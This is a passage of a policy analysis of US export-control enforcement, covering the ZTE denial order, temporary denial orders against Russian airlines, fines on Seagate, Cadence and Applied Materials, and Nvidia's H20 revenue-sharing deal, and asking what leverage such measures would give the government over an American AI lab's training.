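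Reporters asked Reagan that day whether he had caved in to the Europeans. He replied, according to the Reagan Library's transcript, that the agreement was what the United States had "set out to get" and that he had turned to sanctions only after failing to get it. In June he had given a different objective, reconciliation in Poland, and Poland was still under martial law. The government could end the controls and claim success because it could decide what counted as success.

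The companies had little part in this bargain. Reagan's published terms covered what governments would do about gas, credit and technology, and did not require Dresser France to change anything. The TDOs may have helped bring about an agreement among the allies by making the dispute more damaging to both sides. They are much weaker evidence that a company will give up a lawful activity to recover its export privileges, because Commerce never offered Dresser France that trade.

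An American lab could end up in Dresser France's position through its foreign business. If a TDO barred the lab's European subsidiary from servicing American chips in a local data center, for instance, the host government could order the subsidiary to keep the data center running for customers who depended on it. The lab could then be unable to comply with the TDO abroad even if it stopped all training at home. Pressure to stop training in Virginia would not create this conflict, since no foreign government has authority over a data center there.

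## ZTE and the Russian airlines: when losing export privileges stops a business and when it does not

On April 15, 2018, BIS took away the export privileges of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. By May 9 the company had announced that its main operations had stopped. In April 2022 BIS issued TDOs against several Russian airlines, which were still flying American aircraft in breach of those orders more than three years later. A TDO can be as broad as the ordinary denial order that ZTE received, so the legal form explains little of the difference. The companies needed different things from the United States, and only ZTE had something to offer in return for relief.

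### ZTE's first settlement

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE conspired for several years to supply and run telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment, in violation of the US embargo. It also shipped equipment illegally to North Korea. In 2011 its legal department wrote a memorandum on evading American export controls, which the then chief executive approved. When American agents investigated, ZTE falsely told them that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. In early 2016 it formed a team of employees to destroy or sanitize the records of its later Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, then about $150,000.

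In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations, 96 of which concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation. It agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion, including $661 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS suspended $300 million of its share for seven years and also suspended a seven-year denial of export privileges. To keep both suspended, ZTE had to commit no further export violations, submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully. It also had to comply with a separate settlement with the Treasury's sanctions office, including a payment of about $101 million, according to BIS's 2017 order.

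ZTE broke these terms within four months. Its lawyers had written to the government in November 2016 about disciplining the employees involved in the violations, and on July 20, 2017, they wrote again to say that ZTE had carried out the measures. The two letters covered 39 employees. In February 2018 BIS asked what had happened to them, including what bonuses they had received. ZTE issued the letters of reprimand only after BIS asked, more than a year after it had first described them. It had also paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees.

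ZTE admitted the false statements on March 6, 2018. A week later, BIS notified ZTE that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. ZTE answered within three days, citing the reprimands it had by then issued and promising to deduct the bonuses already paid from later ones where Chinese law allowed. BIS activated the denial order 33 days after giving notice, without having to bring new charges.

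BIS could have collected the suspended $300 million instead. It reasoned that ZTE had already paid the US government $892 million and still had not told it the truth, so another payment of about a third of that amount was unlikely to change the company. A large company can treat even a record fine as a cost of doing business, and BIS concluded that ZTE had come close to doing so.

### The shutdown

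The denial of ZTE's export privileges was to last almost seven years, until March 13, 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. The order also bound these suppliers, so BIS could cut off those components without ZTE's cooperation.

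By May 9, 24 days after the activation, trading in ZTE's Hong Kong shares had already stopped. That day, ZTE told investors in a filing that its "major operating activities" had ceased but that it still had sufficient cash.

The damage extended to ZTE's customers. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes "far-reaching, global impacts" on network operators and owners of ZTE phones. Some of those affected were American, since ZTE was the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States. The component makers that had lost a large customer were also American.

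### How ZTE recovered its export privileges

In May, before ZTE and BIS had reached a new settlement, President Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to work with ZTE to get it "back into business", according to International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2018). On June 8 BIS approved a replacement settlement much harsher than the first.

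| Term | March 2017 settlement | June 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| BIS penalty | $661 million | $1.761 billion, including $361 million that ZTE had already paid |
| Part suspended | $300 million | $400 million, which ZTE had to place in escrow |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Audit reports | Six | Nine |

ZTE had 60 days to pay $1 billion and 90 days to put the $400 million in an escrow account at an American bank. BIS kept the denial order in force until ZTE had done both, then lifted it on July 13, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). ZTE had spent 89 days under a denial that BIS had expected to last almost seven years. Wiley puts ZTE's total bill at $2.29 billion, including the criminal and Treasury penalties from 2017.

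BIS also required ZTE to replace its senior leadership and, within 30 days, the entire boards of ZTE Corporation and a subsidiary, ZTE Kangxun, according to an alert on JD Supra. ZTE had to keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. It also had to pay for a team of outside compliance coordinators for ten years. BIS would choose the team, which would answer to BIS and monitor ZTE's compliance in real time, according to Thompson Hine (2018). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) called the lead coordinator's access to the company "unprecedented".

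These are the largest concessions BIS obtained in any of the cases so far. ZTE is unlikely to have agreed to replace every director without the denial order. But BIS had a reason based in export law for each demand, because ZTE's managers had approved the evasion and ZTE had then lied about punishing its employees. None of the terms required ZTE to stop making a product or leave a market.

In April, BIS had doubted that more money would reform ZTE, yet within eight weeks it accepted a settlement centered on $1.4 billion of new money. BIS might reply that the new managers and outside monitors made the difference. A simpler explanation is that once the President had publicly promised to save the company, BIS could no longer credibly refuse relief and could only negotiate the terms. If so, ZTE's concessions understate what BIS could have obtained with the order, and the case shows how quickly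 a president can weaken that leverage for reasons unrelated to export compliance.

Thompson Hine asked in the title of its alert whether Congress would block the deal. Congress had not blocked it when BIS lifted the order five weeks later.

### The Russian airlines

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS required a license to send aircraft or aircraft parts to Russia and adopted a policy of refusing applications. On March 2 it withdrew an exception that had let aircraft fly in and out of Russia without a license. From then on, a Boeing that a Russian airline owned, leased or controlled could not lawfully fly to Russia without a license, even on a passenger flight home, because the flight counted as a reexport. The same applied to an Airbus if more than 25 percent of its content was controlled US content.

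The Russian airlines kept flying after BIS issued TDOs against them. The orders against Aeroflot and Azur Air came on April 7, and one against Aviastar, a cargo airline, followed two weeks later. BIS has renewed all three ever since. It created one-year renewals in August 2023 and began using them for Aeroflot and Azur Air within weeks.

| Airline | First TDO | 180-day renewals | One-year renewals |
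|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot | April 7, 2022 | October 2022, March 2023 | September 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Azur Air | April 7, 2022 | October 2022, March 2023 | September 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Aviastar | April 21, 2022 | October 2022, April 2023, October 2023 | April 2024, March 2025, March 2026 |

The latest renewals for Aeroflot and Azur Air are dated September 11, 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *США продлили на год экспортные ограничения против российских авиакомпаний* (2026). Both airlines will so remain under temporary denial orders until September 2027, more than five years after the first orders.

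BIS supports each renewal with flights it finds in public tracking data. For the September 2025 renewal, it listed 24 Aeroflot flights by four Boeings over about five weeks that summer. Six were within Russia, and the other 18 connected Russia with Belarus, Egypt, the Maldives, Thailand and Turkey. BIS also listed 20 flights, four of them domestic, by four of Azur Air's Boeings between April and September (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For Aviastar, it listed 14 flights by three Boeing 757s in January and early February 2026, all of them domestic, on routes as long as Moscow to Anadyr, near Alaska.

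BIS has known about some of these aircraft from the beginning. It based the original Aeroflot order partly on three Boeings that flew to Russia in March 2022, and two of them were still carrying passengers to and from Antalya, a Turkish resort, in the summer of 2025. One of Azur Air's 757s appears in every renewal from October 2022 to September 2025. An Aviastar 757 that flew from China to Siberia in April 2022 was still flying in February 2026, when it went from Krasnoyarsk to Moscow.

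BIS selected the flights in its lists as examples to prove violations, so the lists don't show how many flights the airlines operated or how many of their aircraft remained in service. They are even weaker evidence about safety and parts, because a tracking record can confirm that a 777 landed in Moscow but not whether a mechanic had postponed a repair or taken a part from another aircraft. The orders could therefore have made flying more expensive or dangerous without the lists showing it. BIS does allow transactions "directly related to safety of flight", but the airline or supplier needs its authorization.

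Whether the orders failed depends on what they were meant to do. BIS described the broader controls on Russia as a way to cut off technology and "atrophy key sectors of its industrial base". By that standard, slow decline would count as success, even if Aeroflot were still flying after four years. But the orders clearly did not make the airlines stop the prohibited flights.

### Foreign airports and a grounded 747

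BIS expected the orders to have the most effect abroad. According to the newspaper Коммерсантъ's *США продлили экспортные ограничения для «Аэрофлота», Utair и Azur Air*, Commerce said the loss of export privileges also prevents companies outside the United States from servicing the airlines' aircraft, which in effect keeps them off international routes. In December 2022 Washington warned Turkey that its citizens could face prison, fines and the loss of their own export privileges if Turkey refueled or repaired Russian airlines' Boeings and Airbuses.

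More than two and a half years after the warning, half of the 44 flights that BIS listed for Aeroflot and Azur Air began or ended in Turkey. Neither the threat against the service companies nor the orders themselves had kept the airlines' aircraft out of the country. The flights do not prove that Turkish companies broke the rules, because an aircraft can carry enough fuel for a short return flight and wait for maintenance until it gets home.

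The Venezuelan cargo airline EMTRASUR, by contrast, lost the use of its Boeing 747 because Argentina physically held it. EMTRASUR had acquired the aircraft in 2021 from Mahan Air, an Iranian airline already under a TDO. Argentina detained it in June 2022. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a TDO against EMTRASUR, which could only make it illegal to service the aircraft or fly it home. An American court transferred ownership of the aircraft to the United States in May 2023. An Argentine judge ordered its release to the US government in January 2024, according to BIS.

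Mahan Air has been under a TDO since March 2008. In October 2026 BIS renewed the order until October 22, 2027, partly because of an alleged covert scheme to move Boeing 777s to Iran through third countries, according to ПРАЙМ's *Минторг США продлил экспортные ограничения в отношении Mahan Airway* (2026). If the allegation is correct, an airline can still add large American aircraft to its fleet after eighteen years without export privileges.

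### Why ZTE stopped and the airlines did not

Losing export privileges affected ZTE and the Russian airlines differently, mainly because of how badly each company needed new American inputs, whether it could find substitutes, how much money and government support it had, and whether it could obtain relief by conceding something.

The airlines depended on American technology at least as heavily as ZTE did, since every aircraft in BIS's lists is a Boeing. But they already had the aircraft, which can fly for decades with maintenance. A phone factory uses up components every day and cannot finish a phone if an essential chip is missing, so ZTE had to stop even though it had other suppliers for 70 to 75 percent of its components. The effect of a denial order therefore depends less on the share of American content than on how soon the company needs its next delivery.

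This also gave the airlines time to look for substitutes. They could keep flying on existing stocks, reuse parts from parked aircraft or buy through intermediaries. BIS's bans on supplies through third countries would have little effect if BIS could not find the seller. BIS's evidence does not establish which of these options Aeroflot relied on. ZTE would have had only weeks to redesign its products around other components or find a way to obtain American ones secretly. Its denial ended after 89 days, so it is unknown whether ZTE could have done either over several years.

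ZTE had enough cash in May 2018 but could not lawfully buy what it needed, and the cash helped only when BIS agreed to accept it as part of a settlement. The Russian airlines had something more valuable than cash, the support of a government that wanted them to fly. The aircraft in BIS's lists all have Russian registrations, and Russian airports and regulators had no reason to enforce an American order against them. Aeroflot could violate its TDO every day in Moscow without risking the arrest of its pilots or the seizure of its aircraft there.

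The airlines could have offered BIS very little in return for relief. To comply, they would have had to stop flying the affected aircraft to and within Russia, and they would have lost much of the business they wanted to protect. They also could not change the policy behind the orders. The Trump administration does not plan to lift sanctions before a ceasefire in Ukraine, according to Ведомости's *Минторг США продлил на год экспортные ограничения против «Аэрофлота»* (2026), and Aeroflot cannot bring one about. Russia's finance minister said after a visit in August 2026 that the two governments had not discussed lifting sanctions.

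In the most recent renewals for which BIS has published a full procedural history, none of the three airlines objected. Nordwind, another Russian airline under a TDO since June 2022, did not object to a renewal either, according to TASS's *US extends export restrictions on Nordwind Airlines for another year*. This may be partly because the suspension of international mail to Russia made it harder for BIS to deliver its requests. A company also has little reason to contest an order that it is already ignoring and cannot negotiate away.

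The denial order was effective leverage against ZTE because the company lost almost everything while the order was in force and could recover most of it by giving up much less. ZTE could pay, dismiss its directors and admit outside monitors, all of which BIS wanted, and then go back to making the same products.

### What carries over to an American lab

The supply cutoff that stopped ZTE would not work the same way against a lab in the United States. ZTE bought American components from abroad, so every shipment to its factories was an export or a reexport. A lab's domestic chip purchases are not exports, and chips arriving from a factory in Taiwan are imports, so a denial order would not ordinarily stop either. A possible exception is a chip that left the United States for packaging or repair and then came back, which a cautious supplier might refuse to sell.

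Like Aeroflot's aircraft, the lab's existing American chips would keep working after the order took effect. Unlike Aeroflot, the lab could use and repair them lawfully. To train larger models, it would need a steady supply of new hardware, as ZTE did, but it could keep buying that hardware in the United States.

Outside the United States, the lab would be in a position more like ZTE's. Suppliers could not export new American chips to its overseas data centers, and technicians could not lawfully service the exported chips already there. An American lab could not carry on regardless, as Aeroflot did, because its executives, bank accounts and most valuable equipment would be within reach of American prosecutors. It would probably obey, giving up foreign activities while it continued to train at home.

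A lab's chances of settling would depend on its record. ZTE had admitted 380 violations when BIS imposed the suspended denial order, and BIS activated the order because ZTE had lied during its probation. If a lab had settled a serious violation, BIS could keep a similar suspended order against it for years and activate it quickly. But training a new model would not trigger that order unless the lab had already agreed to stop training new models.

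The terms of relief would also be different. ZTE gave up money and managers to save its whole business, whereas a lab that agreed to halt training would give up the work its future products depend on to recover its foreign sales and overseas compute. That might be worthwhile if the lab earned most of its revenue abroad or had placed most of its chips there, but a lab with most of its customers and chips in the United States would lose more by halting training than it had lost under the denial order.

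## Civil penalties against Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

Between April 2023 and February 2026, BIS fined three California technology companies, Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials, a combined $648 million for illegal sales to Chinese customers. BIS put Seagate and Applied Materials under suspended denial orders, as it had once done with ZTE, and made all three companies audit their exports. It did not require any of them to change what they made or developed in the United States.

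### The penalties in ECRA

Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, the Commerce Department can impose three civil penalties. It can fine a company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. It can also revoke the company's export licenses and prohibit it from exporting, reexporting or transferring within a country any controlled items. Commerce must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

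Commerce adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, and BIS's *Penalties* page lists it as $374,474 from January 2025. The White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had left it without price data for October 2025. Agencies are to keep using the 2025 figures, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

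The maximum penalty for each violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for transactions above about $187,000, so the price usually determines the maximum for a shipment of AI chips. For small transactions, the fixed amount can produce absurd totals. If BIS treated a million $20 subscriptions to an AI model as a million illegal exports, the maximum would be about $374 billion. BIS has not counted violations this aggressively in practice. It charged Seagate with 429 violations for selling more than 7.4 million hard drives.

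Criminal penalties require proof that the defendant acted "willfully". The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large company, but an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. A convicted defendant forfeits the proceeds of the violation and any property used to commit it. Commerce can also bar a convicted company from exporting for up to ten years and extend the ban to related companies.

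### Fines without intent

A company can owe a large civil fine for an export it believed was legal, because Congress did not include "willfully", or any other general requirement of intent, in the civil provision. Some civil violations do require knowledge, but BIS defines knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true. It can infer that awareness when a company deliberately disregards facts or avoids learning them.

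Intent still affects the size of the fine. ECRA lets Commerce set penalty standards based on factors such as how serious the violation was, how culpable the company was, and whether it cooperated by disclosing the violation.

BIS's guidelines start with a base penalty, which depends on whether the case was egregious and whether the company reported itself. In an egregious case, the base penalty can be as high as the statutory maximum, or half of that if the company reported itself. In other cases, it depends mainly on the value of the transaction and is lower if the company reported itself. BIS then raises or lowers the penalty based on other factors, such as the quality of the company's compliance program.

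BIS accused the German company Exyte of 13 violations involving its Chinese subsidiary. Exyte reported itself and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Disclosure appears to have helped the company. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* points out that most companies that settle pay less than the maximum, and often much less.

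### The three settlements

| | Seagate | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | April 2023 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Product | Hard drives | Chip design tools | Chipmaking machines |
| Main customer | Huawei | A Chinese military university | SMIC |
| Value of transactions | $1.1 billion | $45.3 million for 56 of the 61 violations | $126.3 million |
| Violations | 429 | 61 | 56 |
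| BIS fine | $300 million | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |
| Fine as a share of that value | 27% | 210% | 200% |
| Payment | $15 million a quarter from October 2023 to July 2028 | Half within 30 days, with the rest credited once Cadence paid its criminal penalty | All within 30 days |
| Audits | One external, two internal | Two internal | Two internal |
| Suspended denial order | Five years | None | Three years |
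| Required changes to US production or research | None | None | None |

### Seagate's hard drives

BIS put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it extended the license requirement to certain products made abroad with equipment that was a product of specified American technology. Seagate made hard drives in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. It used such equipment to inspect disks and make the parts that read and write data.

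According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, Seagate wrongly thought that only the last stage of manufacturing counted. Its two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued, became Huawei's only supplier and signed a three-year agreement with it. In 2021, Seagate approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totaling more than $1 billion.

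Seagate's mistake became harder to excuse in January 2021, when an equipment supplier warned it in writing that products made with the supplier's machines could need a license. Seagate kept selling to Huawei until September. At one point it had reduced an American customer's supply to send more drives to China.

The maximum fine was about $2.2 billion, more than seven times the $300 million Seagate agreed to pay. BIS did not explain in the order how it chose that amount, but it estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the illegal sales (BIS 2023). If that estimate is right, Seagate would have been better off giving up the sales. The fine did not threaten its other business, and BIS let it pay over five years.

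### Cadence's design tools

Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. One customer of its Chinese subsidiary, Central South CAD Center, was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers believed to support work on nuclear explosives.

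BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* contains extensive evidence that employees had reason to know who the customer was. In May 2015, an employee in China used both names in an email and warned colleagues that the subject was "too sensitive". Engineers later supervised an installation on the university's campus, and a technician described the site as a military base. A Cadence vice president responsible for Asia knew that the customer designed chips for one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

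Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then transferred software and chip designs from the customer to Phytium, a closely linked Chinese chip company, and tried to transfer hardware as well. Gaps in Cadence's systems also let three other companies on the Entity List download software. The $45.3 million figure excludes the five violations involving Phytium and the downloads, which may be why the fine is more than twice that amount.

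Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a criminal case and pay a fine and forfeiture totaling nearly $118 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). With the BIS fine, that comes to about $213 million, but the agencies counted some of the same money toward both penalties. The combined total was just over $140.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

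A criminal conviction would allow Commerce to bar Cadence from exporting for up to ten years. BIS made compliance with both agreements a condition of any export license or privilege that Cadence held or might seek, but did not impose a denial order, even a suspended one. The plea agreement added three years of probation, during which Cadence must avoid further violations, according to Tech Edition (2025).

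The settlement did little to disrupt Cadence's business because the company had dropped the customer almost five years earlier. Cadence could still develop its design tools in California and sell them to other customers, including lawful ones in China.

### Applied Materials' Korean assembly line

The Applied Materials penalty is the clearest case of BIS imposing the maximum fine for what the agency accepted was a misunderstanding. In Gloucester, Massachusetts, the company made ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon. On September 25, 2020, BIS sent it an "is informed" letter requiring a license to sell these and certain other items to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

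Applied Materials applied for licenses but worried that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. The company began building part of each machine in Gloucester and sending it to South Korea with almost all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested the machine before shipping it to SMIC.

The company's trade staff believed that this work "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products, which would not need a license. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the machines remained American because production began in Massachusetts and the parts needed to complete them came from there. The fine of $252,500,300 was exactly twice the value of the transactions.

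The company had begun planning the Korean operation in spring 2020, before BIS restricted SMIC. The day after the "is informed" letter arrived, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. Applied Materials estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so it had a strong reason to find another way to supply SMIC. The restriction pushed some work abroad, but the company went on supplying its other customers from its American plant in Gloucester and expanded production capacity there.

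The two audits of Applied Materials must cover sales of chipmaking equipment to or within China in 2026 and 2027. The company must also continue export training and maintain internal channels for reporting concerns, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at the company.

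### The claim of an 18-fold increase

In a joint statement about semiconductor smuggling in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments claimed that penalties in export control cases had risen 18-fold over the Biden administration, according to Business Today. It is unclear from Business Today's report whether the figure compares totals, yearly averages or typical cases, or whether it includes criminal penalties.

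The claimed 18-fold increase is hard to reconcile with total fines. BIS fined Seagate $300 million under Biden, so an 18-fold increase would require at least $5.4 billion under Trump. BIS's fines under Trump against Cadence, Applied Materials and Exyte total about $349 million, or about $395 million with Cadence's criminal penalties. The claim could be correct for total penalties only if the government had collected or imposed about $5 billion more in other cases.

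The departments may have compared shorter periods. Cadence's penalty was the largest standalone BIS fine against a company in more than two years, according to Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025). A comparison that started after Seagate's settlement would leave out a very large Biden-era fine and make the increase look much bigger.

The departments also claimed that penalties had reached "new highs", but in February BIS had called the Applied Materials fine its second-highest ever, a ranking that holds only if ZTE's much larger penalty is excluded. BIS did take a larger share of the transaction value in the 2025 and 2026 settlements than it took from Seagate, but that is a much weaker claim than an 18-fold increase.

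### Why a settlement can control future conduct

A fine punishes past exports and does not itself require the company to hire auditors, replace managers or stop a lawful activity. ECRA's other civil penalties affect a company's later conduct only by taking away its licenses or its ability to export. If BIS won a contested case against an AI lab, it could punish the lab's illegal exports and restrict later ones, but it could not order the lab to stop training models as part of the fine.

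A settlement can include promises about future conduct because the company agrees to them. ECRA preserves Commerce's authority to "compromise and settle" cases. A company may prefer audits and a smaller fine to a hearing that could end with the maximum fine and the loss of its export privileges. Applied Materials settled for the maximum fine but kept its export privileges.

BIS can enforce the promises with a suspended denial order, which works much like probation. For both Seagate and Applied Materials, BIS agreed to waive the denial at the end of the probationary period if the company made its payments and submitted its audits on time. If the company fails to do either, BIS can activate the denial and revoke its existing licenses. The denial would then last the full five years for Seagate or three years for Applied Materials, even if the probationary period was almost over.

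BIS could activate ZTE's denial for a new export violation or a false statement, whereas the orders against Seagate and Applied Materials list only missed payments and audits as grounds for activation. If an audit uncovers a violation, the company must give BIS the supporting documents. BIS could then bring a new case, but under the orders' wording the violation alone would not trigger the suspended denial.

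The denial order threatens Applied Materials far more than the fine did. The fine was about 1 percent of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal 2022. About 90 percent of its revenue came from abroad during the violations, and it exported machines directly from Gloucester to customers around the world. The company has a strong reason to complete the two audits, because they cost very little compared with losing the ability to export for three years.

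A suspended denial order could enforce a halt in training only if a lab had agreed to that halt in order to avoid the penalties it might face at a hearing. None of the three companies made a comparable concession. BIS asked them to obey export law and prove that they were doing so, which they had to do anyway.

### What a fine would cost a frontier lab

A lab with annual revenue of $70 billion would take in about $192 million a day, so a $300 million fine like Seagate's would equal about a day and a half of revenue. The fine would hurt more if the lab were losing money, since it would have to come from cash or new investment. Even so, the lab would be unlikely to abandon a major training run to avoid it.

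Its exposure would be far greater if it carried out a large volume of illegal transactions. If they were worth $10 billion, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion, or about three and a half months of revenue. A lab might reach $10 billion in illegal transactions by continuing to serve foreign customers after BIS imposed a license requirement on its models, if hosted access counted as an export.

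The actual fine could be much lower. Seagate paid about 14 percent of its maximum, and the same percentage here would be $2.7 billion, or two weeks of revenue. But Applied Materials paid the full maximum, so a lab could not count on a discount. A real possibility of a $20 billion fine might persuade the lab to accept outside audits, new managers or limits on its foreign business, though halting training would be a much larger concession.

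The lab could also keep its potential penalties from growing without halting any training. Once it understood that certain sales were illegal, it could stop them or apply for licenses. It would still owe penalties for past violations, but further training in the United States would not increase them.

BIS also imposes large fines too slowly to interrupt a particular training run. It settled with Seagate about nineteen months after the last illegal sale, and with Cadence and Applied Materials about three and a half years after each company's last violation. A lab could train several generations of models in that time.

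## Nvidia: export licenses as a bargaining tool, and an investigation without a denial order

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the largest American supplier of AI chips, would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling a chip called the H20 to China. These sales were legal, unlike the exports for which Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials paid the government. In 2026 Nvidia came under scrutiny because billions of dollars' worth of its chips had allegedly reached China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List that November, but by early December it had announced no penalty or denial order against Nvidia.

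### From a license requirement to a share of revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the performance limits BIS had set for chips sold to China. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company it needed a license to send the H20, or any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. Nvidia said in a securities filing that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

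Nvidia was left with H20 chips that few other customers wanted. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplier commitments, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The charge was more than twice the $1.761 billion penalty in ZTE's 2018 settlement, though BIS had not accused Nvidia of breaking any rule.

In July the government assured Nvidia it would grant the licenses after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, so the government was bargaining mainly with China. It asked Nvidia for nothing until August, when Trump said he had requested 20 percent of the revenue and settled for 15. AMD, a rival chip designer, accepted the same terms.

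The government cannot have collected much. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of H20 revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. Chinese authorities also discouraged local companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump offered to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 percent. BIS issued a rule in January 2026 that replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter had to show that American customers had enough supply, limit the computing power it sent to China to half of what it sold in the United States, and screen its buyers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

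The last condition helped the government collect its money. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, which could otherwise go straight to China. The testing brought them into the United States, where the government imposed a 25 percent import tariff on them. But two months after Trump's decision, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

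### Export taxes and license fees

Critics of the revenue share objected that the Constitution forbids it: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value rather than the port services the exporter used. A levy of 15 percent of revenue has the same defect, since BIS does no extra work on a license when the chips cost more.

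Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weak defense for the government, because Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chips without a license and had already lost billions of dollars when the government required one. A better defense is that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China is never "exported from any State". The government loses that defense under the H200 arrangement, which brings the chips through the United States. It relies instead on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. A court would have to decide whether a tariff on chips that enter the country only to be tested and sent to China is in substance an export tax.

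ECRA raises a separate problem because it prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The government could argue that the ban doesn't cover Nvidia's 15 percent, since Nvidia would owe it only after making a sale, by which time BIS would have finished considering the application. That reading would leave the ban with very little effect, because BIS could charge any amount for a license if it collected the money after finishing its review.

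The government's 15 percent share was also open to a policy objection. Taking it does not reduce any danger that H20s in China pose to the United States, and if they pose none, BIS had little reason to require a license. The administration argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a reason to allow the sales but does not explain why the government should take a share of the revenue.

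Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue but little reason to, because it would keep 85 percent of the revenue from sales it could not make without licenses. The government got Nvidia to promise something unrelated to export compliance in return for those licenses, which it had not done with ZTE or any of the three California companies. But the bargain is limited evidence of leverage over an AI lab, because Nvidia promised only part of the income that the licenses made possible, whereas a lab needs no license to train in the United States.

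### Megaspeed

In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, which develops data centers in Southeast Asia, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) cites $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that China could not freely buy. The Week's *Lutnick feels the heat over Nvidia scandal* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw records showing that Megaspeed arranged to buy nearly $12 billion of chips and redirect them to companies inside China.

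Shipping the chips into China without a license would have been illegal. But Chinese companies could rent chips in overseas data centers, and The Standard reports that earlier rules did not fully cover this. Nvidia ordinarily needed a license to sell to a company in Singapore only if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, or if Nvidia knew that the chips would go there. Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter to Lutnick that describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. If Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips, some of Nvidia's sales could have been illegal even if the chips never left Southeast Asia.

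In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, investigators visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's summary of the two departments' joint account.

Commerce could have added Megaspeed to the Entity List at any point in this period, but did not until November 23, 2026. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the same day. BIS will probably refuse to license shipments to any of them.

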